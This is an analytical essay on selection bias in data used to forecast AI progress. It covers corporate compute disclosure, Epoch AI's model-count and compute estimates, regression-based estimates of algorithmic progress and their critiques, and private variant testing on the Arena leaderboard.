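The fall from 58 to 40 overstates the change in companies' behaviour. Wan and colleagues kept only 9 of the 100 indicators the same, wrote 55 new ones and adapted the other 36, making several of them stricter. They also scored a different set of companies. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI entered the index for the first time, and all four finished in the bottom half. In 2024 all 14 companies prepared their own reports, but in 2025 only 7 of 13 did, and the researchers compiled the rest from public information. The researchers' reports scored about half as much on average as the companies' own, partly because companies reveal new information when they prepare a report themselves.

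Comparing only the nine companies scored in both years removes some of these problems. Seven of them scored lower in 2025. Wan and colleagues give exact changes for eight of the nine, and those eight fell by about 6 points on average. Most of the 18-point drop therefore comes from scoring a different set of companies, which is itself a selection effect. Even the 6-point fall could partly reflect the stricter questions.

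Better evidence comes from companies that stopped publishing information they used to publish. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, reported 6 × 10^23 FLOP for its 2024 model and gave no figure in 2025. It also stopped reporting the size of its training data, one of the numbers needed to count operations. OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power.

A low score for disclosure doesn't always prevent outsiders from estimating training compute. Meta scored zero for disclosing Llama 4's training compute, but it reported 7.38 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. At a peak speed of about 990 trillion operations per second and 40% utilisation, that is roughly 10^25 FLOP for the Llama 4 models together. DeepSeek gave no total either, but it disclosed its hardware and training time. For OpenAI and Anthropic, outsiders have to rely on leaks, financial data or benchmark scores.

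### How much the missing figures affect model counts

Epoch AI argues that missing compute figures make little difference to its forecasts of the number of large models. Since 2010, the number of notable base models has grown by 12% a year, and the number with a known compute figure by 18%. Extending both trends gives 88 notable base models in 2025, 61 of them with a known compute figure, and 155 in 2030, 140 of them with a known compute figure. The gap of 15 models in 2030 is small compared with the difference between Epoch AI's conservative scenario, with 68 models, and its aggressive one, with 310.

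However, the two forecasts for 2030 are close only because the number of notable base models with a compute figure is projected to grow faster than the total number of notable base models. The forecasts imply that the share with a figure will rise from 63% in 2023 to 90% in 2030. By 2032, the forecast for models with known compute would exceed the forecast for all models, which is impossible. If the share stayed at 63%, only about 97 of the 155 models in 2030 would have a figure. The faster growth partly reflects improved coverage of compute, and recent disclosures give little reason to expect that improvement to continue.

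The size of the missing models matters as well as their number. Epoch AI assumes that future models will have the same spread of sizes as past models with known compute. If the missing models are mostly very large, it will forecast too few models near the frontier even if the total is right. Epoch AI found that using the spread from an unusual year could change its forecast counts by up to a factor of two.

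Epoch AI also tested its method on past data. Its forecasts were off by an average of 5 models at two years ahead and 8.5 at five years ahead. But the test compared the forecasts with later records in the same tracker, so models that never got a compute figure couldn't add to the measured error. Epoch AI says its forecast covers only the kind of model that would enter its notable list. A forecast of all models, such as one used to plan regulation, would also have to account for the rest.

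### Reporting lag

Epoch AI dates each model by when its developer published, announced or released it, which can be months after training ended. A constant delay moves the whole trend later without changing its slope, but a growing delay lowers the slope. Suppose training compute grows fivefold every year and the delay lengthens from six months to a year over a two-year period. The models released at the start and end of that period finished training only 18 months apart, so compute appears to grow by a factor of about 3.3 a year.

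The number of notable models released each year with known compute has fallen slightly since 2021, and Epoch AI attributes part of this to models being added to its database late. Its evidence is that a copy of the database from a year earlier also showed a decline, but one that began in an earlier year. A real decline would have kept the same starting year, whereas one caused by late additions would start later and later as staff filled in older years. This is good evidence that lag explains part of the fall. It doesn't show that lag explains all of it, as Epoch AI's aggressive scenario assumes when it extends the 25% annual growth of 2010 to 2021.

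### Models that companies don't release

In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability, and intended it to help them secure their software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, June 2026) found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of trend. On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use with added safeguards (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, June 2026). A trend fitted only to generally available models would have shown the jump about two months late.

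A restricted model can still enter a tracker if its developer announces it, and Epoch AI's tracker has a category for models that the public can't use. A model that nobody outside the company knows about is a harder problem. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

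In its May 2025 report, Epoch AI considered it likely that the largest models at any given time would be publicly known. This made sense when companies needed revenue and sold access to their best models soon after training them, but it is harder to defend after the Axios report. The largest models may still usually become known eventually if companies keep releasing or at least announcing them. However, a more powerful model hasn't necessarily used more training compute, because better methods can also improve a model. Some gap between internal and public models is also normal, because companies test models before releasing them.

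That gap distorts a trend only if it changes over time. Suppose the compute of the largest internal model grows fivefold every year, and define the gap as the ratio of that model's compute to the largest public model's. The table shows the growth a forecaster would see in public models over two years.

| Gap at the start | Gap after two years | Growth in public models' compute |
|---|---|---|
| 4× | 4× | 5× a year |
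| 2× | 8× | 2.5× a year |
| 8× | 2× | 10× a year |

Growth in public training compute equals internal growth divided by growth in the gap between them, measured as a ratio. A constant gap of any size does not affect the public growth rate. Public data understate internal growth when the gap widens and overstate it when the gap narrows, such as when a company releases models it had held back. If internal compute keeps growing 5× a year, extending the 2.5× public trend for another three years assumes that the gap will keep doubling every year, until the largest internal model uses 64 times as much compute as the largest public one.

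The trend in publicly released models is still the right one for some questions, such as what criminals will be able to do with models anyone can buy. The trend in companies' internal models matters more for predicting how soon AI will speed up research inside the companies that build it.

### Estimates of companies' total compute

Researchers can check on hidden models by estimating each company's computing power, since this doesn't depend on what the company says about any model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) does this for five developers, using the companies' statements about electrical power, financial filings, analysts' estimates and Epoch AI's own study of data centres. It measures capacity in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

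| Developer | Estimated capacity, December 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The evidence is best for OpenAI, the only one of the five to have disclosed figures for its electrical power capacity over several years. That capacity roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. The training compute of public frontier models grew at a similar rate, 4 to 5 times a year, so there is no sign that OpenAI was, through the end of 2025, putting a fast-growing share of its computing power into undisclosed training runs.

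The check is loose because capacity covers research, training and serving customers together. If OpenAI had used all the chips it had at the end of 2025 for a single 100-day training run at 40% utilisation, the run would have used about 6 × 10^27 FLOP. That is 60 times 10^26 FLOP, a level that Epoch AI estimates a model first passed in February 2025. But about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving customers, and most of its research compute in 2024 went to experiments, not final training runs. A real hidden run would therefore have been much smaller, but these figures aren't enough to estimate how much smaller.

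The capacity estimates also stop before the events of 2026. Spending data are more recent, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that compute spending grows about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. In the third quarter of 2026, computing power and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion. If companies were keeping ever larger models to themselves, their compute would probably grow faster than the training compute of public models. Serving more customers would have the same effect, so telling the two apart would require regular figures on how each company divides its compute between research and customers.

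## Estimates of algorithmic progress from published models

AI models improve partly because developers use more compute and partly because they find better ways to use it, such as new designs and cleaner training data. Algorithmic progress is the reduction over time in the compute or data needed to reach a given level of performance. If a developer needed 10^22 FLOP to reach a certain test score in 2020 and only 10^21 in 2022, algorithms became ten times as efficient in two years.

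No tracker lists algorithmic progress, so researchers infer it from published models. Developers decided how much compute and data each model got, and those decisions can bias the estimate even if the dataset includes every published model.

### The estimate from published models

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered more than 400 language models, mostly from about 200 papers, with scores on three standard tests of text prediction. Only about 231 had the test score, publication date, parameter count and training dataset size that the method needs.

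Their method starts from a scaling law, an equation that relates a model's loss to its size and its training data. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. With model size left out, the equation is

*L* = *B* / (*D* × e^(*r*(*Y* − *Y*₀)))^β

Here *L* is the loss, *D* is the number of training tokens, *Y* is the year of publication, *Y*₀ is a reference year and *B* is a constant. The exponent β determines how quickly loss falls as data grows, and *r* is the rate of algorithmic progress. The term with *r* makes a given amount of data worth more each year, because newer algorithms learn more from each token. Taking logarithms turns the equation into a straight line that a regression can fit:

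ln *L* = ln *B* − β ln *D* − β_year(*Y* − *Y*₀)

The coefficient β_year equals β × *r*, so dividing β_year by β gives *r*, the rate of progress. Ho and colleagues estimated β_year at 0.036 and β at 0.040, which gives *r* = 0.9. At that rate, a token becomes worth twice as much about every nine months. Their full equation has a second term for the number of parameters, and they combined the two rates into one for compute.

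Ho and colleagues concluded that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a gain of about 2.8 times a year. The version they presented at the NeurIPS conference has a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, equivalent to a gain of 1.5 to 64 times a year. Over 2014 to 2023, the central estimate implies a gain of about 22,000 times, but they warned that they had not directly observed a gain of even 10,000 times in their data.

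### Why developers' choices bias the estimate

The equation assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given time. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that this would put Anthropic, xAI and university researchers level in 2025. Whitfill therefore adds a term ε for how much better or worse a developer's algorithms are than the trend for that year:

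ln *L* = ln *B* − β ln *D* − β_year(*Y* − *Y*₀) − βε

Nobody outside the company can observe ε, so the regression must omit it. This biases the estimates if *D* depends on ε, which it probably does, because developers usually test their algorithms in small experiments before deciding how much data and compute to commit. This is Heckman's missing-variable problem again, but here the missing cases are training runs that developers decided against, rather than models that a tracker overlooked.

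Suppose developers with better algorithms also use more data. Their models do well for both reasons, but the regression can only attribute the improvement to data, so the estimate of β is too high. Because datasets have also grown over the years, overestimating β means attributing to data some of the improvement that came from better algorithms over time, so the estimate of β_year is too low. Both errors reduce the ratio β_year/β, making algorithmic progress look slower than it was. If developers with better algorithms use less data, both errors reverse and progress looks faster than it was.

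Whitfill's proof can be condensed into two formulas. Let *g* be the yearly growth in ln *D*, and let *k* be the covariance of ln *D* and ε, divided by the variance that remains in ln *D* once its trend over time is removed. In a large sample,

estimated β = β(1 + *k*)

estimated *r* = (*r* − *gk*) / (1 + *k*)

If data and algorithms are both improving and *k* is above −1, the bias in *r* has the opposite sign to the covariance.

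Ho and colleagues had already noted that compute and algorithms improved together over the years, which made their effects hard to separate. That correlation makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. The correlation Whitfill describes is between developers in the same year, and it does bias the estimate.

### Which way the bias goes

Whitfill argues that the covariance could be positive, because companies with the largest datasets tend to have the best engineers, who also develop the best algorithms. He argues that it could also be negative, because a company with much better algorithms can release the leading model without using much data, and then has little reason to use more.

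*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, may be an example of the negative case. It estimates that the least compute needed to reach a given capability level falls by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where a version was posted, objected that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely believed to have used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. If the first model to reach a capability level is unusually inefficient, the next few will make progress look very fast.

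Publication probably pushes the covariance in the negative direction too. A model trained on little data is unlikely to be published unless its algorithms are good, whereas a very large model can be published because of its size. Small datasets would then tend to go with good algorithms among published models, even if developers had picked dataset sizes at random. When a paper reported ten or more models, Ho and colleagues prioritized those with the best scores in their category, which may have added to this effect.

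### How large the bias could be

Whitfill ran a simulation with the dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' data, setting β to 0.37 and the true rate of progress to 45% a year, about half of what they had found. The regression estimated the rate at 16.5% when the correlation between ln *D* and ε was +0.5, and at 93% when it was −0.5. Whitfill advises against taking the exact numbers seriously, since they depend on how much algorithms differ between developers, which nobody knows.

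A comparison with controlled experiments suggests that the estimate from published models may overstate algorithmic progress. DeepMind's experiments for its Chinchilla scaling law, and a later reanalysis of them, put β at about 0.37, compared with 0.04 from published models. The experimenters kept the algorithm fixed and varied the data themselves, so developers' choices can't have biased the higher figure. Dividing β_year by 0.37 instead of 0.04 would make the estimated rate of algorithmic progress about a ninth of what Ho and colleagues found. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, because the two results could differ for many other reasons.

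Ho and colleagues have a different explanation. About 80% of their models with known compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, and in most of that range it is hard to tell the Chinchilla law from an earlier one by OpenAI. Their loss falls with compute at almost the same rate as in OpenAI's law, which also came from controlled experiments. Later researchers traced errors in OpenAI's exponents to its small models and other details of the set-up, which weakens the support this match provides.

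Whitfill's own formulas suggest that selection can't explain the whole gap. For a true β of 0.37 to be estimated as 0.04, *k* would have to be about −0.89. With that *k* and an estimated *r* of 0.9, the true *r* would be negative if datasets grew by more than about 11% a year. They grew much faster than that, so algorithms would have been getting worse. The ninefold figure avoids this only by assuming that the estimate of β_year was right, but selection strong enough to distort β that much would also have distorted β_year.

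Anson Ho, the first author of the original paper, called Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). Ho still thinks progress is severalfold a year, partly because different methods give similar answers. This agreement is weak evidence if the methods all use published models, since they could share the same bias. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) adds that three well-known estimates of about threefold or fourfold progress a year measure different things. Two measure the efficiency of training, and the third measures the efficiency of running a finished model.

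### Experiments that fix the compute

Researchers can retrain old and new algorithms with the same compute, so the comparison no longer depends on how much compute each developer chose to use. Several teams have done this since 2025, all with small models.

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) distinguished advances that help at any scale from those that help only with a lot of compute. In experiments with nanoGPT, a small open-source language model, the advances that help at any scale gave a combined gain of up to 3.5 times.

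In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) took a small modern Transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from replacing the LSTM, the Transformer's predecessor, predicted a 21.7-fold reduction in compute, but the researchers measured a 7.9-fold reduction when they tested all the improvements together.

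They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, so the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. They extrapolated to a typical 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP and estimated that all the changes they considered add up to a 3,360-fold gain since 2012, or 2.1 times a year. Two changes account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale: the switch to Transformers and the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size against data.

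This creates a second problem for estimates from published models. If a design introduced in 2017 becomes more valuable as compute budgets grow, a regression on publication dates will show steady yearly progress even if nobody invents anything after 2017. The measured rate also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers, which use only part of the network for each token, improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but 0% a year relative to ordinary Transformers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the point and calls the conventional formula, in which capability is algorithm quality times compute, misspecified.

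In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured the effects of algorithms and data separately. They took one published training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained the combinations with up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The 2019 pair was GPT-2's recipe and web pages linked from Reddit, and the 2025 pair was OLMo-2's recipe and the heavily filtered UltraFineWeb. Better data gave a 12-fold gain and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain. The 2025 pair improved on the 2019 pair by 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years, which is less than the 44 times expected from multiplying the two gains.

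*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) uses results from a public contest to train a model the size of GPT-2 Small to a fixed loss as fast as possible. The contest fixes the training data and hardware, and entrants have cut the compute required by a factor of about 30. Although the contest began in 2024, Gundlach spreads the gain over the seven years since GPT-2 came out, reasoning that entrants were largely catching up with progress made since then. That gives an improvement of 1.61 times a year.

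| Estimate | Method | Training compute (FLOP) | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Regression on published models, 2012–2023 | mostly 4 × 10^17 to 10^22 | 2.8× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Retraining, 2012–2023 | 10^18 | 1.58× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | The same, extrapolated | 1.3 × 10^22 | 2.1× |
| Patel and Han | Retraining, 2019–2025 | 10^19 | 1.57× |
| Gundlach | Training contest, 2019–2026 | about 10^18 | 1.61× |

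A ninefold correction to the estimate from published models would leave about 1.1 times a year, which is below every experimental result. The small-scale experiments suggest an overstatement closer to twofold. At 1.6 times a year, the compute needed halves about every 18 months instead of every eight. Selection does not explain all of that gap, because Gundlach and colleagues' totals leave out improvements in data, and Patel and Han expect that some of the newer methods help only at larger scales than they could test.

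The experimenters' choices could also bias these estimates. Gundlach acknowledges that the 2025 study covered the innovations that had mattered most historically, which were those that worked at scale. Patel and Han say their results are sensitive to which recipe and dataset they chose to represent each year. Researchers have worked for years on training Transformers well and for far less time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The 2.1 figure is the least certain because Gundlach and colleagues trained their LSTMs with less than 10^17 FLOP and extrapolated by about five orders of magnitude.

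### Gains from post-training methods

Developers can also improve a model after its main training run, for example by teaching it to use a search engine or prompting it to reason step by step. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) measures such methods by their compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with compute *C* does as well with the method as a model trained with *C′* without it, the gain is *C′*/*C*. Most of the methods reviewed had a gain above 5, and some above 20.

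Davidson and colleagues took their results from published papers, usually those that introduced each method, rather than running experiments. The researchers who invent a method also choose which benchmarks to report and which models to compare it with, and methods that don't work are seldom published. The gains vary enormously by test. InstructGPT, OpenAI's method of fine-tuning a model on human feedback, showed a gain of more than 3,900 times at following instructions and none on many other language benchmarks. A technique that retrieves similar text to help with prediction showed a gain of more than 43 times on one dataset and less on others.

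The estimated gain also depends on the comparison model. Toolformer, a small model that learned to use tools such as a calculator, beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much compute, so Davidson and colleagues put the gain above 20. But their definition requires a comparison model that makes the best use of its compute, and GPT-3 predates the Chinchilla rule. Ho and colleagues calculate that following the rule would have cut the compute needed at around GPT-3's scale by a factor of 1.75 to 4. With a comparison model trained that way, the same result would support a gain of only about 5 to 11.

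Many of the figures are minimums and may be too low, because Davidson and colleagues often knew only that the improved model had beaten a particular larger one, when it might have beaten an even larger one too. They had little confidence in any single estimate but considered the estimates informative taken together. However, averaging them does not remove an exaggeration that most of the papers share.

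## Private testing and selective reporting on leaderboards

Researchers who invent a post-training method choose which of its results to publish, and companies that submit models to a leaderboard often have the same choice. A company can test many versions of a model and publish only the best score. The published scores are then a selected set, even if the leaderboard covers every publicly available model. Most of the evidence about the size of this effect comes from Arena. Its scores have been useful for medium-term projections of AI capabilities, according to the forum post *what is lmarena actually measuring*.

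### How votes become scores

A simple count of wins would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength, β, and assumes that the chance of one beating another depends only on the difference between their strengths:

*P*(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^(β_j − β_i))

Arena finds the model strengths that make the recorded votes most likely, then multiplies them by about 174 (400 / ln 10) and adds a constant to put them on an Elo-like scale. A model wins half the votes against an equally rated model, about 53% with a 20-point lead, and 64% with a 100-point lead. Arena can compare models that were never paired, because if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, the formula implies that A would usually beat C.

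Ratings have random error because each is based on a limited number of votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) calculates that a rating from *n* votes against equally strong opponents has a standard error of about 347/√*n* points. That is about 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 after 3,000.

### Publishing the best of several scores

Suppose a company tests *N* variants of a model that are all equally good. Chance gives each a slightly different score, and the company publishes only the highest. That score is too high on average, because the variant with the highest score is probably the one that had the luckiest votes. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then

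expected excess = σ × E_N, where E_N = ∫ *x* *N* φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)^(*N*−1) d*x*

φ(*x*) is the height of the standard normal curve at *x*, and Φ(*x*) is the area under the curve to the left of *x*. The integral contains a product because the largest of *N* errors equals *x* only when one error equals *x* and the other *N* − 1 are smaller.

| Variants tested | E_N | Excess with an error of 10 points |
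|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 12 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 25 |

With about 1,200 votes per variant, each score has an error of about 10 points, and the best score among 27 variants is on average about 20 points above its true value. This excess grows quickly over the first few variants and slowly after that. Singh and colleagues approximate E_N as √(2 ln *N*), which is too high when *N* is this small. For 27 variants it gives 2.57 instead of 2.00.

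An excess of this size can change a ranking. If a rival company submits a single model that is truly 15 points better than the 27 variants, it will still score about 5 points lower on average than the highest-scoring variant.

In practice the variants differ in quality. If their true ratings have a standard deviation of σ_true, their scores have a standard deviation of √(σ_true² + σ²), and the best score is expected to exceed the average true rating by E_N times that amount. Part of this gap is real, because the variant with the best score is probably also a better model than average. The real share is σ_true² / (σ_true² + σ²).

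If the variants' true scores have a standard deviation (σ_true) of 20 points and the measurement error has a standard deviation (σ) of 10, the best score among 27 variants is about 45 points above the average variant. The chosen variant is about 36 points better than average, so its score overstates its ability by only 9. Larger real differences between variants therefore increase the company's gain from testing but reduce the error in the published score.

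### The evidence in *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Singh and colleagues analysed about 2 million votes and copies of the public ranking from January 2024 to April 2025, which covered 243 models. Several of them work at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on Arena. They began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in fewer battles than its commercial rivals.

Arena's public data leave out private tests, so the researchers collected 5,864 battles themselves between January and March 2025. A script asked each unnamed model to identify itself. Arena discards votes when a model reveals its identity, so this also kept those battles from affecting the ranking. The researchers attributed 27 private variants to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon, and found none from academic labs. Meta ran its tests shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models, and it had 16 more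 variants on Arena's separate ranking for models that interpret images.

These counts are approximate. Some models whose answers identified them as ChatGPT had names that marked them as Arena's own experiments, and 14 others gave no usable answer. The three months included the run-up to a big Meta launch, so Meta's count may be unusually high.

To estimate the benefit of private testing, Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants with an average rating of 1200. Testing 20 variants raised the expected best score by about 50 points. A summary box in the same paper gives a gain of about 100 points from only ten variants, but the main text and appendix do not support that figure. A 50-point gain from 20 variants implies that their scores had a standard deviation of about 27 points, several times the voting error after 3,000 votes, so most of the simulated gain comes from real differences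 between the variants.

In March 2025 the researchers also ran a live test, submitting two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, one of Cohere's smaller models, without telling Arena that they were the same. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

Each of the identical copies had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so chance could easily produce a 17-point gap between them. The test shows that voting noise alone can move a model several places, but it gives no evidence that the noise is larger than the Bradley–Terry model predicts. The 38-point gap between the two versions of Aya Vision 32B is a little over twice its standard error, so at least part of it is probably real.

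### Sampling, removals and access to data

Arena decides how often each model appears in battles. Singh and colleagues found that the most frequently shown models from OpenAI and Google appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with 3.3% for the only model they saw from Reka, a startup. These are daily maximums from samples of roughly 150 battles, so they overstate the usual rate for a company with many models, just as the best of several scores is too high. However, chance cannot explain a tenfold difference between companies.

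Extra battles make a rating more precise without raising it on average. Companies benefit from them mainly because they receive more of users' prompts. A company that runs its own model sees every prompt Arena sends to it, whereas one that relies on another firm to host its model could request only 20% of the data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while the 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%.

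The researchers tested the value of this data by fine-tuning three copies of a model with 7 billion parameters, using Arena conversations for 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, with GPT-4o as the judge. The win rate was 23.5% with no Arena data, 42.7% with 30%, and 49.9% with 70%, which is 112% higher than with no Arena data. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, both copies trained on Arena data did slightly worse than the one without it.

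Repeated prompts may be part of the explanation. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025. Training on such prompts resembles contamination more than selection bias, but the two look the same on a trend line.

Arena also removes older models from battles. By April 2025 it had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, but its official list of retired models had only 47. It had dropped 89% of fully open-source models, 88% of open-weight ones and 80% of proprietary ones.

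Removing models from a leaderboard can distort comparisons over time because the prompts change. The non-English share of prompts rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, so old and new models' ratings are based on different mixes of prompts. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, four models competed on two kinds of task while the mix gradually changed. Removing one model halfway through put the remaining models in the wrong order. Removal could make a real trend look steeper or flatter, depending on which models the newer prompts favour.

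### LMArena's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimates the benefit from private testing at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The company, since renamed Arena, adds that this bias shrinks to zero as new users vote.

The two sides nearly agree on how much luck alone inflates the top score. At 3,000 votes the standard error is 6.3 points, so the best of 50 equally good variants will score on average about 2.25 standard errors, or 14 points, too high. Singh and colleagues' approximation gives 17.7 points.

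The bias shrinks as new votes come in. If Arena combines the votes from before and after a model's release, a 20-point excess based on 1,200 private votes falls to about 10 points after 1,200 new votes, and to about 2 points after 10,800. Forecasts based on release-day ratings therefore include the full excess, but very little of it remains in ratings from several months later.

The dispute over the 50-point and 100-point figures concerns real differences between variants. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena objects that the researchers chose the spread of the simulated scores themselves, that this choice determined the result, and that they mixed real differences with random error. LMArena doesn't consider the real differences a problem, because it sees helping companies find their best model as part of a benchmark's job.

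The formula for unequal variants supports LMArena on this point. When the variants differ a lot, most of the gain from choosing the best one is a true increase in how often Arena's voters prefer the model. But Singh and colleagues are right that companies do not compete on equal terms if one submits the best of 27 candidates and another submits its only one. The published rating can be accurate for the model but a poor guide to which company builds better models on average.

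The two sides also disagree about several facts:

- **Whether the policy was secret.** Singh and colleagues call private testing an unstated policy. LMSYS (2024), the research group that started Arena, had published rules in March 2024 under which companies could test unreleased models anonymously and withdraw them. Those rules didn't mention testing many variants at once, and LMArena promised in its reply to make this explicit.
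- **Who could use it.** LMArena says every developer could test as many variants as its system had room for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine models in 2025. Singh and colleagues say they learned of the practice only after asking about their own model's low sampling rate. Both can be true, since a right that few developers know about will mostly benefit those with close ties to the organisers.
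- **The share of open models.** LMArena puts it at 40.9% of battles and says that Singh and colleagues made it 8.8%. The smaller figure covers only fully open-source models. Adding the open-weight models brings the researchers' total to 38.6%, close to LMArena's.
- **The 112% gain.** LMArena points out that the training experiment used a fixed set of prompts and an AI judge, with no human votes. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its results correlate at 98.6% with Arena's human rankings. A correlation across existing models doesn't guarantee that a model trained on Arena data would gain as much with human voters, so the experiment is better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size.

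Neither side's argument applies to the case that drew the most attention. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, the version of its Maverick model on the leaderboard was not the one that people could download. In a statement reposted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made clear that it had customised the listed version to appeal to human voters. The news site The Decoder reported that the ordinary version did significantly worse. More votes would not have fixed this error, because people were voting on a different version from the one they could download.

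### What Arena has changed since

LMArena (2025) published a new policy on 27 May 2025, stating that every developer may test multiple variants before release. If a developer had tested more than ten in parallel, LMArena would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. LMArena also promised to publish a list of retired models and all the votes behind the public ranking.

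Under the threshold of ten, a developer with ten equally good variants and 3,000 votes for each would still gain about 10 points from luck without any label on the score. Arena closed this gap on 18 September 2025 by tagging as "preliminary" any model that it had tested anonymously before release, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). The tag stays until the model has "enough" fresh votes, but Arena no longer specifies how many.

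Other rules address the Llama 4 problem. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, lets a developer get a score before its model is generally available only if the developer confirms in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If they turn out to differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can retest it.

Arena has not adopted the two changes that would have the most effect on selection. Singh and colleagues recommended that it publish every variant's score, with no option to withdraw, and cap the number of variants each developer can test, for example at three at a time. Arena's latest policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, allows multiple variants without a stated cap, and Arena shares private test results only with the developer. Outsiders therefore can't look up how many variants a company tried and subtract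 the expected inflation from its score.

The minimum number of votes has also fallen. The May 2025 policy called for 3,000, or fewer if the result was already clear, while the latest version requires at least 1,000 and typically more. At 1,000 votes, the best of 27 equally good variants would be rated about 22 points too high on the day of release. Such ratings are tagged as preliminary, but a forecaster who downloads a list of ratings may not see the tag.

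Arena now corrects for unequal sampling by reweighting the votes, and at least a fifth of its battles are between public models. It also gives each model a range of possible ranks based on the confidence intervals. This range accounts for random error in the votes, but not for the bias from choosing the best of several scores.

LMArena has sold evaluations to AI developers and other businesses since September 2025 (LMArena, 2025), so some of the companies it ranks may also be its customers. This gives it a reason to keep private testing attractive, but it also depends on the public trusting its ranking.

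### Scores that developers report themselves

Arena at least applies the same voting procedure to every model. Developers who publish their own test scores when they announce a model also choose the benchmarks and the testing conditions.

Choosing which benchmarks to report can bias comparisons in the same way as choosing which variants to report. Suppose two models are equally good on average across 20 benchmarks, but the gap between them varies from one benchmark to the next with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the developer of one model reports only the five benchmarks where it does best relative to the other, that model will appear to be ahead by about 6 points, even if every reported score is correct.

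The effort setting controls how long a model reasons before it answers. Companies now sell the same model at several settings, and the highest usually costs the most to run. Arena's changelog for September and October 2026 lists Claude Opus 5.5 at "medium" in its search ranking, "high" in its text ranking and "max" in its web development ranking. Arena includes the setting in the model's name, so readers can tell these entries apart. A forecaster who shortens all three names to "Claude Opus 5.5" may compare one model at its highest setting with an older one at a lower setting.

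The test setup includes the harness, the software that gives a model its task and tools and carries out its actions. In July 2026 Arena listed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol twice in its coding ranking at the same effort level, once with OpenAI's Codex harness and once without it.

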